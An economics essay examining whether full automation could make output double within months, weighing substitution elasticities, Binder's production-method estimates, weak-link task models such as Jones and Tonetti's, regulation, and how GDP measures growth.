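Most research on substitution concerns capital and labour. Robert Chirinko reviewed the American evidence in 2008 and concluded that the elasticity was probably between 0.4 and 0.6. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval (2021) used census records of individual factories to compare those in places with high and low wages. Such wage differences last for decades, so the factories had time to adapt. They also counted substitution between factories, which happens when cheaper labour lets factories with many workers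 undercut more mechanised rivals. For American manufacturing as a whole, they found an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7.

The true figure may be lower. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias, which occurs when some results are more likely to be published than others. They also corrected for the use of differences between countries, which vary in many ways besides wages, and for the many studies that ignored what firms' use of capital reveals about substitution. The 0.3 figure depends on the researchers' judgement about which methods are best, but an elasticity of 1 now looks too high for ordinary machinery.

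This is consistent with human labour having been a bottleneck. Under full automation, labour would instead be plentiful, and buildings and equipment would be scarce. A low elasticity would then limit how far extra robots could make up for a shortage of factories. These estimates do not measure how well automated tasks can make up for tasks that only people can do, which is the elasticity that Jones and Tonetti emphasise.

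Energy is much harder to replace at short notice. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, fitted a model of the whole economy to American data on fossil fuels. They found a very low short-run elasticity of substitution between energy and the combination of capital and labour. When oil prices jumped, the economy used nearly as much energy per unit of output as before and paid more for it. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, however, energy-saving technology improved much faster. Hassler and colleagues conclude that capital and labour can replace a significant amount of energy over the long run.

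#### Computing and AI research

Evidence on whether computing and researchers can replace each other in AI development is much weaker. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) compared how much computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek each used per employee between 2014 and 2024 with the price of computing relative to wages. If that relative price halves and companies use more than twice as much computing per employee in response, the elasticity is above 1.

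Using raw computing, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would mean that a large supply of AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of computing. But AI models became much larger over the period, so a realistic experiment needed more computing. When they instead counted the number of experiments that could be run at the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

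They had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, which could by itself push the second estimate towards zero. Other researchers have assumed a value instead of estimating one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses an elasticity of 1 between computing and scientists in its main model, then tests how much this choice matters. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1 between research tasks, but models only the computing that runs AI researchers, not the computing they would need for experiments.

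Binder's one-year doubling time requires no research, so a low elasticity here would not rule it out. A low elasticity would be a bigger problem for forecasts that growth will keep speeding up as AI systems invent better technology. Even for those forecasts, the shortage of chips might be temporary. Whitfill and Wu consider a fixed supply of chips, but an economy that doubled its chip factories every year or two could run more experiments each year.

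### Why does the time available matter?

Before a company builds a factory, it can choose a design that uses less fuel or fewer workers. Once the factory is running, the company can change little except its operating hours. Elasticities measured over a few months are therefore close to zero for many inputs, while those measured over decades reflect new equipment, new designs and the closure of old plants.

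Rapid growth would shorten the wait for new equipment. In an economy that grows at 0.02 per year and loses 6% of its capital to wear each year, about two-thirds of the capital is more than five years old. At a growth rate of 0.59, only about 4% is that old. If a suitable design already exists, most of the economy could be using it within a few years, even if nobody altered the old factories.

Designs that still have to be invented take longer, as did much of the energy-saving technology that followed the oil shocks. Whether AI could shorten that process depends partly on how much of it is thinking and how much is building and testing prototypes. The short-run figures are probably the better guide during the first doubling, when old factories still make up most of the economy.

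### Can small price changes predict the effect of a very large one?

Economists estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from modest differences in wages, but full automation would change the price of labour much more. In Binder's central case, a robot and its computing do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. The next table applies the CES formula to price falls of 10% and 92%. The last column assumes that labour initially makes up two-thirds of the combined cost of labour and machinery.

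| Elasticity | Labour per machine, if labour is 10% cheaper | Labour per machine, if labour is 92% cheaper | Machinery per unit of output, if labour is 92% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% more | 2.1 times as much | 29% less |
| 0.5 | 5% more | 3.5 times as much | 48% less |
| 0.7 | 8% more | 5.9 times as much | 64% less |
| 0.9 | 10% more | 9.7 times as much | 77% less |

Researchers studying small wage changes have to distinguish a 3% increase from a 10% increase, and errors in the data could easily hide the difference. For the large price fall, the same uncertainty is the difference between saving less than a third of the economy's machinery and saving more than three-quarters.

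The elasticity may also change as prices change. If wages fell by 10%, a builder might hire a few more labourers but would still dig foundations with an excavator. If they fell by 92%, the builder might find it cheaper to use dozens of robots with shovels, a method too expensive to show up in present-day data. In that case the measured elasticity would be too low. But a steelmaker can't replace a furnace with any number of workers, so in steelmaking the measured elasticity could be too high once the easy substitutions have been made. The CES formula allows for neither possibility because it assumes the same elasticity at every price.

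### What happens when production methods change?

Binder considers 2017 methods a cautious assumption because companies designed them for human workers at human wages. He has repeated his calculation with methods better suited to robots, using only technology that exists now or that American industry used in the past. He starts from a growth rate of 0.68 per year, which accounts for a separate construction delay in each industry but not for costlier mining or a switch away from fossil fuels.

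#### Adapting today's factories

The safest change is to remove inputs that businesses need only because they employ people. An automated mining company would not need a payroll or offices for managers, its trucks would not need cabs, and its processing plants would not need locker rooms. Binder removes offices and most personnel services entirely and takes 10% off the cost of vehicles and industrial buildings designed around people. Lawyers and accountants are harder to classify, because an automated firm would still need contracts and audits, so he makes a rough guess. These changes raise growth from 0.68 to 0.88, mostly because the economy no longer has to build and maintain office space.

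Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the productivity range makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could improve, such as management and research. That implies a gain of roughly 12% in manufacturing, and he assumes 10% elsewhere. Half of this gain comes from saving labour, which hardly helps when labour is already cheap.

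Companies could also build things that don't last as long, as in Binder's design for one-year solar panels. At an interest rate of 5%, it makes sense to pay extra for a machine that will run for 30 years. If the economy doubled every year, companies would do better to build a lighter machine and put the savings into a second one. But the lighter machine would wear out sooner, and some parts can't be made lighter, such as foundations that have to support a certain weight and wires that have to carry a certain current. Using separate limits for each type of capital, Binder finds that cheaper and less durable designs would raise growth from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings.

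Finally, companies could use more labour and less machinery. Binder applies the CES formula to each industry, with an elasticity based on the work of Chirinko and of Oberfield and Raval. Half of the industries then cut their machinery per unit of output by more than 50%, and half use more than twice as much labour as before. He warns against taking the resulting growth rates too seriously, because he applies estimates from small wage changes to a price collapse.

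#### Why older methods reproduce faster

Past American production methods give some evidence of what labour-intensive industry looks like. The maximum growth rate calculated from the US tables, assuming labour is free, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades companies replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. That capital requirement limits growth in an economy that can manufacture its workers.

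Suppose a modern steel mill has $2 million of machinery and five workers, while an older mill makes the same amount of steel with $1 million of machinery and fifty workers. If each worker is paid $70,000 a year, the older mill spends $3.15 million a year more on wages, so the modern mill is much the better choice. If machines that cost $10,000 each to build replace the workers, the older mill needs $1.5 million of capital in total and the modern one $2.05 million. For fast growth, it would then be better to build the older kind of mill.

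Binder tests this with tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He imagines each year's economy as a separate island with its own methods. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers, which it ships to the others. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to supply its own construction and business services. A 1972 aluminium smelter, for example, has to use 1972 builders and law firms. A computer program then finds the combination of methods that gives the fastest growth.

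Binder could compare the products of 97 of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables with those of at least one earlier year. The program uses methods from the oldest tables for most heavy materials and methods from 1987 for most machinery. The next table compares the results with those from adapting present methods.

| Production methods | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
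| 2017 methods, without buildings and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, less durable capital and more labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6½ months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without buildings and services for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with better management and less durable capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4½–5 months |

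The last row also leaves out buildings and services for human workers. It doesn't include the CES adjustment, because the older methods already use more labour and adding both would count the same savings twice. Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

#### Which steps are least secure?

The slower end of that range has much better support than the faster end. For the rate of 1.12, Binder uses goods he can compare in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and his only other change is to remove what human workers need. Rates above about 1.3 depend on comparisons that are harder to check. For many kinds of machinery, he compares the inflation-adjusted value of factory shipments in 1987 and 2017, which works only if the price index captured every improvement in quality.

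The limits on how far companies could reduce the durability of their capital are also uncertain. Claude estimated them by considering the parts of each type of equipment, and no measurements support the individual figures. Binder thinks the overall result is more reliable than those figures, because most equipment has a core that engineers could not make much lighter.

The older data also have weaknesses. For 1947, Binder had to borrow the mix of buildings and equipment from 1963. He also assumes that running plants around the clock would have raised output by as much in every year as in 2017. If factories were busier in the postwar boom of 1947 than in 2017, they had less idle time to use, and the calculation overstates how productive the older methods were. The main results also assume that wood takes about three months to harvest and mill from existing forests. Allowing a full year changes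 the growth rates for older methods by between 0.15 and 0.45.

Some of the method's limits work in the other direction. It makes each industry adopt all of a single year's techniques, whereas real engineers could combine a simple 1947 building with a modern control system. Even the 1947 techniques suited workers who cost far more than robots would. Real hourly pay in 1947 was perhaps a third to a half of its present level, while Binder's machine workers would cost 8% of today's pay. The best techniques for labour that cheap may never have existed in the United States.

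The largest omission is energy. Older factories often burned more fuel for each tonne they made, and Binder has not recalculated the effects of depletion or electrification for the new mix of methods. With 2017 methods, switching to solar power and batteries lowered growth from 0.79 to 0.45 per year. If the switch reduced the range of 1 to 2 per year by the same proportion, growth would be about 0.57 to 1.14, and output would double every 7 to 15 months. Applying Binder's rule for how much people consume would lengthen the doubling time to between one year and a little over two. Better-suited methods would then roughly offset the growth lost by giving up fossil fuels, leaving the doubling time close to Binder's original range.

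## What if some tasks still need people?

Binder's doubling times depend on machines doing every job in production. If a few essential jobs still needed people, output would depend on how much of that work people could do, however many robots and power plants the economy built. Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that limits output because it improves more slowly than the others. Many economists who expect modest growth from AI rely on this argument.

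### The weak-link argument

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist explains that he drew partly on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in which some rubber seals stiffened in cold weather and leaked. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for the failed seals.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in 2019, treating it as the latest stage in a long process of automation. In their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that people still do can hold back total output. But they noted that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas. They therefore disagree with Binder mainly about what happens before automation is complete.

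Charles Jones's favourite example is computing power, which has grown about 100-million-fold since the early 1970s without a matching rise in productivity. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, Jones writes, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He also notes that there are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. Jones says this is because radiologists do much more than read scans.

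Jones and Tonetti calculate how much a country would gain if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts. If those tasks now account for a share s of income, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. If machines did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of income, output would rise by a little under a fifth at their preferred elasticity of 0.3.

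In the second case, holding everything else fixed means that the former office workers do nothing. If they all moved to physical work and were as good at it as the people already there, the number of physical workers would double and output would rise by 48%. If the economy also doubled its capital, output would be 2.4 times its starting level. Weak links would still limit the gain, but much less.

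### If machines did 95% of the work

Consider an economy with 100 equally important tasks and one worker for each. Machines then take over 95 of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts at no cost. With an elasticity of one half, the CES formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.95/x + 0.05/y)

where x is the amount of each automated task and y the amount of each human task, relative to the start. As x grows without limit, the first term disappears and output is 20 times y. If the workers on the five human tasks stay put and nobody joins them, y is still 1 and output rises 20-fold. If all 100 workers share the five tasks, y is 20 and output rises 400-fold.

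With fixed proportions, output can't exceed y, so it doesn't rise if workers stay where they are, and rises 20-fold if they all move. The table also shows how long an economy growing at 30% a year would take to make the larger gain.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if workers stay put | Output if all workers move | Years of 30% growth, if all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 times | 11 |
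| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times | 14 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times | 16 |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times | 23 |

These gains happen only once. After that, output grows only as fast as the amount of work people get done on the tasks that still need them. Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at such tasks by 0.5% a year. If the workforce also grew by 1% a year, output would grow by 1.5% a year and take 46 years to double. Better machines would add nothing, because the economy would already have all the machine work it could use.

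A permanent weak link therefore limits how large the economy can get more than how fast it can grow on the way there. Machines would not be free or unlimited, so the economy would need time to build them. On Binder's timetable, the first two doublings together take about six years, and each later one takes a little over a year. If people reinvested nearly everything, a 20-fold expansion would then take about nine years, with growth averaging 40% a year. That would be explosive growth, even though people still did one task in twenty and growth later fell almost to nothing.

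### Does one human task in twenty still allow 20-fold growth?

In reply to the weak-link argument, Binder says the economy could still grow 20-fold if people had to do only one task in twenty. His figure assumes that tasks are done in fixed proportions, which is a cautious assumption about how far one task can substitute for another. However, it also assumes that the whole workforce moves to the remaining tasks and does them as well as the people who already do them.

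The United States has 165 million workers, and about 157 million of them would have to change jobs. If only a tenth of them could, the amount of human work on the remaining tasks would rise 2.9-fold instead of 20-fold. If all of them moved but were half as productive as the workers already doing those tasks, it would rise 10.5-fold.

It also matters whether the remaining tasks need the same skills. Jones and Tonetti give five examples of work that people may still do for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. An office worker might learn to help in a kindergarten within months, but would need years to become an electrician. With fixed proportions, the scarcest skill would set the limit, so a surplus of kindergarten helpers would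 not relieve a shortage of electricians.

The people who moved would need tools and workplaces too. More importantly, the machines doing the other 95% of tasks would have to produce 20 times as much, which would take roughly 20 times the present capital.

Binder's figure could be too low if machines kept taking over the remaining tasks. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the economy could grow 40-fold when people do one task in forty, and 100-fold when they do one in a hundred. Output could therefore keep doubling every year only if the share of tasks that need people halved every year. In practice, whether weak links would slow growth depends mostly on how quickly machines took over the last tasks.

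### How fast has automation been?

Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure this for the past. They assume that a company can do any task with people or machines and uses whichever is cheaper. The two cost the same at the point when the company switches, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while the person hardly does. They point out that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

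No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different years. For American private business, the estimated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

They then divide up the growth of output per worker. When labour's share of income is steady,

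growth of output per worker = growth of people's own productivity + x/(1 − σ)

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. "People's own productivity" also includes any improvement that helps people and machines equally. The second term reflects workers concentrating on fewer tasks. With x at 1.7% and an elasticity of 0.3, it comes to 2.4% a year, slightly more than the whole 2.3% growth they measure. That leaves about −0.1% a year for everything else.

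Machines, in contrast, improved quickly. Their productivity on the tasks they already did grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth.

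In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the estimates from ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the lower limit on the gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the main finding almost disappears.

The elasticity between tasks is also uncertain. They choose 0.3 partly because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1. Those estimates include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. This argument is reasonable, but it only sets an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks.

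The same formula can show how fast automation would have to proceed for the economy to grow rapidly. The next table uses an elasticity of 0.3 and assumes that people's own productivity doesn't change.

| Growth of output per worker, per year | Remaining human tasks that machines take over each year |
|---|---|
| 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 80% | 34% |

Explosive growth would require automation about ten times as fast as in the past. For the economy to grow by 80% a year, Binder's main estimate, machines would have to take over more than a third of the remaining tasks every year. At that rate, the share of tasks done by people would fall from 19%, its level in 2023, to less than 1% in a little over seven years. So an economy held back by tasks that still need people can grow that fast only while it is rapidly automating them.

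### What do Jones and Tonetti forecast?

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. Output rises, and a fixed share of it pays for more research. They summarise the strength of this loop in a single number, Φ. If total output is 1% higher, the resulting ideas and automation eventually raise output per person by Φ%. In the long run,

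growth of output per person = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, the formula no longer applies and growth keeps accelerating.

They run the model with two sets of numbers. One continues the historical pattern of American business, which gives a Φ of 0.95. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which gives a Φ of about 2. Jones calls the second scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

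Each scenario has three possible endings. In one, people always have to do 3% of tasks. In another, machines eventually do everything. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

If the historical pattern continues, the eventual outcome makes little difference over the next 75 years. In the draft of 29 March 2026, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. That gain was 19% in the January draft and 15% in Jones's slides from 1 May, but the acceleration is slow in all three versions.

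If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, growth in the historical scenario eventually approaches 19% a year, although this takes a very long time. Even this slow scenario could therefore end with incomes doubling about every four years. The 19% figure is sensitive to Φ, and would be 9% if Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95. If people always have to do some of the tasks, growth instead falls to 0.5% a year.

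With Moore's law everywhere, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 in the March draft. In the May slides, it reaches 13% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so by then the model has stopped describing a real economy. The scenario's dates are already doubtful because the March draft starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual US rate.

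Epoch AI's GATE model produces much faster growth from partial automation. In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do rises with the computing used to train it, and the amount of work AI does depends on the computing available to run it. Growth can therefore speed up well before AI can do every task.

Growth depends heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining human tasks. Suppose machines take over 30% of these tasks and do them in unlimited amounts, while the displaced workers all move to other tasks. With an elasticity of one half, output doubles. If this takes three years, the economy grows by about 27% a year. At the historical rate of automation, it would take 21 years, and growth would be about 3.5% a year. GATE's fast growth therefore depends on AI learning new tasks quickly as companies use more computing.

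### Would AI automate the last tasks faster?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. He thinks it measures past automation well but is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to be different. He suggests several changes to the model, most of which would raise its predicted growth.

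The model assumes that new ideas improve machines on all tasks alike, but inventors could concentrate on the tasks that hold back growth. If a shortage of electricians were costing trillions of dollars, companies would work especially hard on robots that could rewire buildings. Energy-saving technology improved faster after the oil shocks of the 1970s for much the same reason. A defender of the model could answer that companies have always had good reasons to automate their most expensive work, and still automated only 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year. However, the reward for automating a task would be far larger if it were one of the last.

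Coey also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. This changes less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace people completely within a task. If digital workers could do every task, the outcome would be the same as under full automation. But if they could write software and not rewire a building, rewiring would still be a weak link.

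He adds that AI could make research itself more productive. Jones and Tonetti assume, based on past data, that doubling the level of technology takes eight times as much research. If AI cut this to four times, Φ in the historical scenario would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would keep accelerating, but still slowly. By a rough formula in their paper, an economy that started at 2% growth would take more than a century to reach the point where the model gives infinite income.

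AI might also improve itself much faster than it improved other technology, and Coey notes that a model with only one kind of idea cannot represent this. This limitation matters more if better AI could also design robots to do the physical work. Otherwise, a defender of the model could argue that better AI would mainly do more cognitive work, and that even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth.

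Finally, people often use AI as a tool to help them do a task. If AI made electricians 5% more productive every year, the weak link itself would improve by 5% a year, and total output could grow as fast. Jones and Tonetti find little sign of such gains in the past. But if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, people's own productivity could have grown by as much as 1.1% a year.

Coey concedes that it is much easier to suggest changes than to build a better model. He gives no growth rate for any of his suggestions, so they show where the forecast could be wrong but not by how much.

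#### When will robots be able to do general work?

The Bayesian Investor blog makes a simpler objection. In a July 2026 post, its author expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He expects robots to be able to do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. After that, he thinks, the weak links would mostly be things like energy, and the elasticity between human and automated tasks would no longer matter. He believes Jones's model would give much the same growth as his forecast if it used his assumptions about automation.

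His main reason is that recent AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to many others, whereas earlier machines did one job each. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they would barely show such a change. He cites measurements by the research organisation METR showing that AI systems can complete increasingly long computer tasks, and claims that this pattern will extend to physical work.

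This claim is the least certain part of the argument. Some robots have shown impressive dexterity in the laboratory, but they are still far from being able to rewire an old house without supervision. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than 20 years after driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by the US military in 2005.

Factories would also have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable. If each replaced four workers, a year's production could do the work of 6 to 12 million people, a small part of the world's workforce. These figures make explosive growth in the early 2030s unlikely even if the software is ready. They are much weaker evidence about 2040, because ten annual doublings would increase production a thousandfold.

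### Does every human task hold back growth?

So far, we have assumed that every task is essential. The economist Pascual Restrepo questions this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which considers an economy where AI can do any human work if it has enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which isn't.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) formally defines a task as a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task also grows without limit or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Producing electricity is probably a bottleneck, since every factory needs it. Live theatre probably isn't, because the number of performances doesn't affect how quickly the economy can build power plants.

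Suppose machine-made goods are 95% of output and live performances are 5%. If the goods double every year while the number of performances stays the same, after five years the economy has 32 times as many goods. If total output is the sum of the two at their original values, it is about 30 times its starting level. If the economy needs the two in fixed proportions, output has not grown at all.

Restrepo concludes that machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people might still do some of the supplementary work. Growth would then depend on how fast computing expanded. Wages would approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income would approach zero. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share approaches 100% if some tasks always need people, because those people are then the scarce input.

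By this distinction, several of Jones and Tonetti's examples look supplementary. The economy could build more steel mills without more kindergarten classes, night care or professional sports. Electrical work and business negotiations are more likely to be bottlenecks, but even these might be avoidable. For example, robots could put up a new building with standard parts instead of rewiring an old one. This strengthens Binder's case, because his doubling times concern physical output. It does less to show that everything people value could grow as fast.

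#### What if physical work is much harder to automate?

Restrepo's result assumes that machines can do every bottleneck task with a finite amount of computing. Bara drops this assumption for physical work. He relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects. If machines could never do some essential physical task, people would keep doing it and labour would keep a positive share of income, at least when the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work is 1.

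In his numerical example, cognitive and physical work are equally important and the supply of computing grows by 22% a year. Machines can do all the cognitive work after about 11 years, but not all the physical work until year 92. Between those dates, output grows at half the rate of computing, or about 10% a year. That is slower than explosive growth but as fast as the total output of Japan or China grew during their booms.

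The long gap depends on two extreme assumptions. Bara sets the computing needed for physical work at ten million times that for cognitive work, the largest ratio consistent with his sources. With the smallest ratio, a hundred times, machines could do the physical work after about 35 years. If the supply of computing also doubled every year, they could do it after about ten. The example shows how the computing needed for physical work could delay full automation, but it isn't a useful forecast of the date.

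### Tasks kept human by law or choice

People may keep some work for themselves even when machines can do it. Jones suggests that we may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people. Fans still watch human chess players, for example, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades. Many people might also want a human nurse, teacher or priest.

These preferences would do little to slow the growth of physical output, because most of the work isn't needed to produce physical goods. They could slow it indirectly if people spent so much on human services that they saved less, but spending on nurses and musicians uses little steel or machinery.

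Laws could slow growth more. Governments already let only licensed people prescribe drugs, fly passenger aircraft and approve the design of large buildings. A rule that people must teach young children wouldn't delay factory construction, but a rule that an engineer must inspect every new power plant could become a bottleneck if the number of plants doubled every year and the number of engineers didn't. Regulators could relax such a limit by approving a standard design once and letting companies build it many times. A law that allowed robots in factories only under human supervision would be harder to work around.

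#### Would competition undo the restrictions?

Binder's argument that competition would push countries to save more also applies to regulation. Suppose one country allows full automation and grows at 0.32 per year, his estimate that accounts for consumption, while another restricts it and grows at 0.03. Even if the first country's economy starts at one-twentieth the size of the second's, it catches up in about ten years. The first country could then build far more weapons. The second might have to drop its restrictions long before that, and a single country that refused to restrict automation could force the others to follow.

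Japan is a precedent for this kind of pressure. Its rulers limited foreign contact for more than two centuries, but after American warships arrived in 1853, it reopened to trade and soon began to industrialise. But many restrictions have survived for decades despite competition. Much of Europe grows almost no genetically modified crops, although American farmers plant them widely, and Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while China was building new ones.

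These cases are limited evidence about full automation because the countries gave up relatively little. Germany could import electricity, and Europe could import animal feed. Neither faced a rival whose economy was doubling every two years. If automation brought growth that fast, keeping a strict ban would be much more costly than any of these policies has been.

Governments could reduce the pressure by agreeing on common limits. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, such as ASML and Zeiss, so a small group of countries could restrict the computing available to everyone else, at least until others built their own supply chains. But such agreements need inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. An industrial economy that doubled every year or two would be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory,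 but the country that built it might already have a large lead by the time its rivals were sure.

Competition would also affect some restrictions much more than others. A country could keep human judges, nurses and teachers and lose little industrial growth if it automated its mines and steel mills. It would face the most pressure from rivals to drop rules that kept people in bottleneck work.

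## Would GDP double when physical output does?

GDP could grow more slowly than physical output because it includes the work of human teachers, nurses and musicians, which needn't limit how fast power plants are built. If machine-made goods became very cheap and people spent most of their money on human services, physical output could double every year while GDP grew by only a few per cent.

### How statisticians add up growth

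Real GDP growth is the growth in the quantity of everything an economy produces, leaving out changes in prices. To calculate it, statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the rule for consumption, which also works for GDP:

real growth = sum of (each product's share of spending × growth of its quantity)

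If food takes 20% of spending, 1% more food adds 0.2% to growth.

Suppose people initially spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on human services. The quantity of goods doubles every year, while the quantity of services stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, the price of goods relative to services falls by three-quarters with each doubling. People then buy twice as many goods at a quarter of the relative price, so their spending on goods relative to services halves each year.

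| Year | Quantity of goods | Goods' share of spending | Total output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 1/5 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 1/9 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 5 | 32 | 1/33 | 1.94 | 3% |

Total output never exceeds twice its starting level, however many goods the machines make.

The answer would be very different if statisticians valued every year's output at one year's prices. At year 0 prices, output after five years is 16.5 times its starting level, but at year 5 prices it is only 3% higher. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to value output at a single base year's prices. It now updates the prices every year and links the yearly growth rates, a method called chain-weighting. The agency's 1995 explanation of the change, quoted in a comment on *What do GDP growth curves really mean?*, mentions the "spectacular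 fall in computer prices".

With full automation, machines could also nurse and teach. The slow-growing part of GDP would then be the services people still wanted from other people, plus things nobody can make more of, such as natural beaches and historical artefacts.

### New factories count as output

The example above leaves out investment. Statisticians count a new factory in GDP as it is built, before it has sold any products. So GDP also depends on how much of the machines' output goes into making more machines.

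Suppose an economy starts by spending 40% of its income on consumer goods, 40% on human services and 20% on new factories and equipment. Machines make the consumer goods, factories and equipment, and their combined output doubles every year. In a "consuming" economy, output of consumer goods and of new factories and equipment both double. In a "building" economy, consumption stays the same and all the extra output goes into factories and equipment. For simplicity, assume machines can switch between the two kinds of output at no cost, so both always have the same price.

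| Year | Machine output | GDP of the consuming economy | GDP of the building economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.4 | 19.6 |

In the consuming economy, the price of goods collapses and GDP levels off at 2.5 times its starting level. In the building economy, shoppers have no more goods than before, so prices hold up, and GDP growth rises from 60% in the first year to 96% in the fifth. Binder expects robots, factories and computer chips to take resources that people would otherwise have consumed, so the start of a transition to full automation might resemble the building economy. If so, GDP would grow rapidly during the construction boom and might slow sharply once people began to consume the new factories' output.

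If the building economy then switches production to consumer goods until it has the same mix as the consuming economy, the two produce the same things in the same amounts. But the building economy's GDP has risen 19.6-fold and the consuming economy's only 2.4-fold. The building economy's GDP didn't fall during the switch, because total machine output stayed the same.

Economists call this path dependence. Trammell points out that it can also arise from consumption alone, because people divide their spending differently as they get richer. In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and produces 5% more each year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, and music as well, but GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1% as they spend more of their money on music. New products could keep slowing GDP growth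 even if machines made all of them.

A country's GDP also depends on where its equipment comes from, because GDP excludes imports. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that the boom in AI investment has added less to US growth than the headline spending suggests, because companies import much of the hardware.

### Baumol's cost disease

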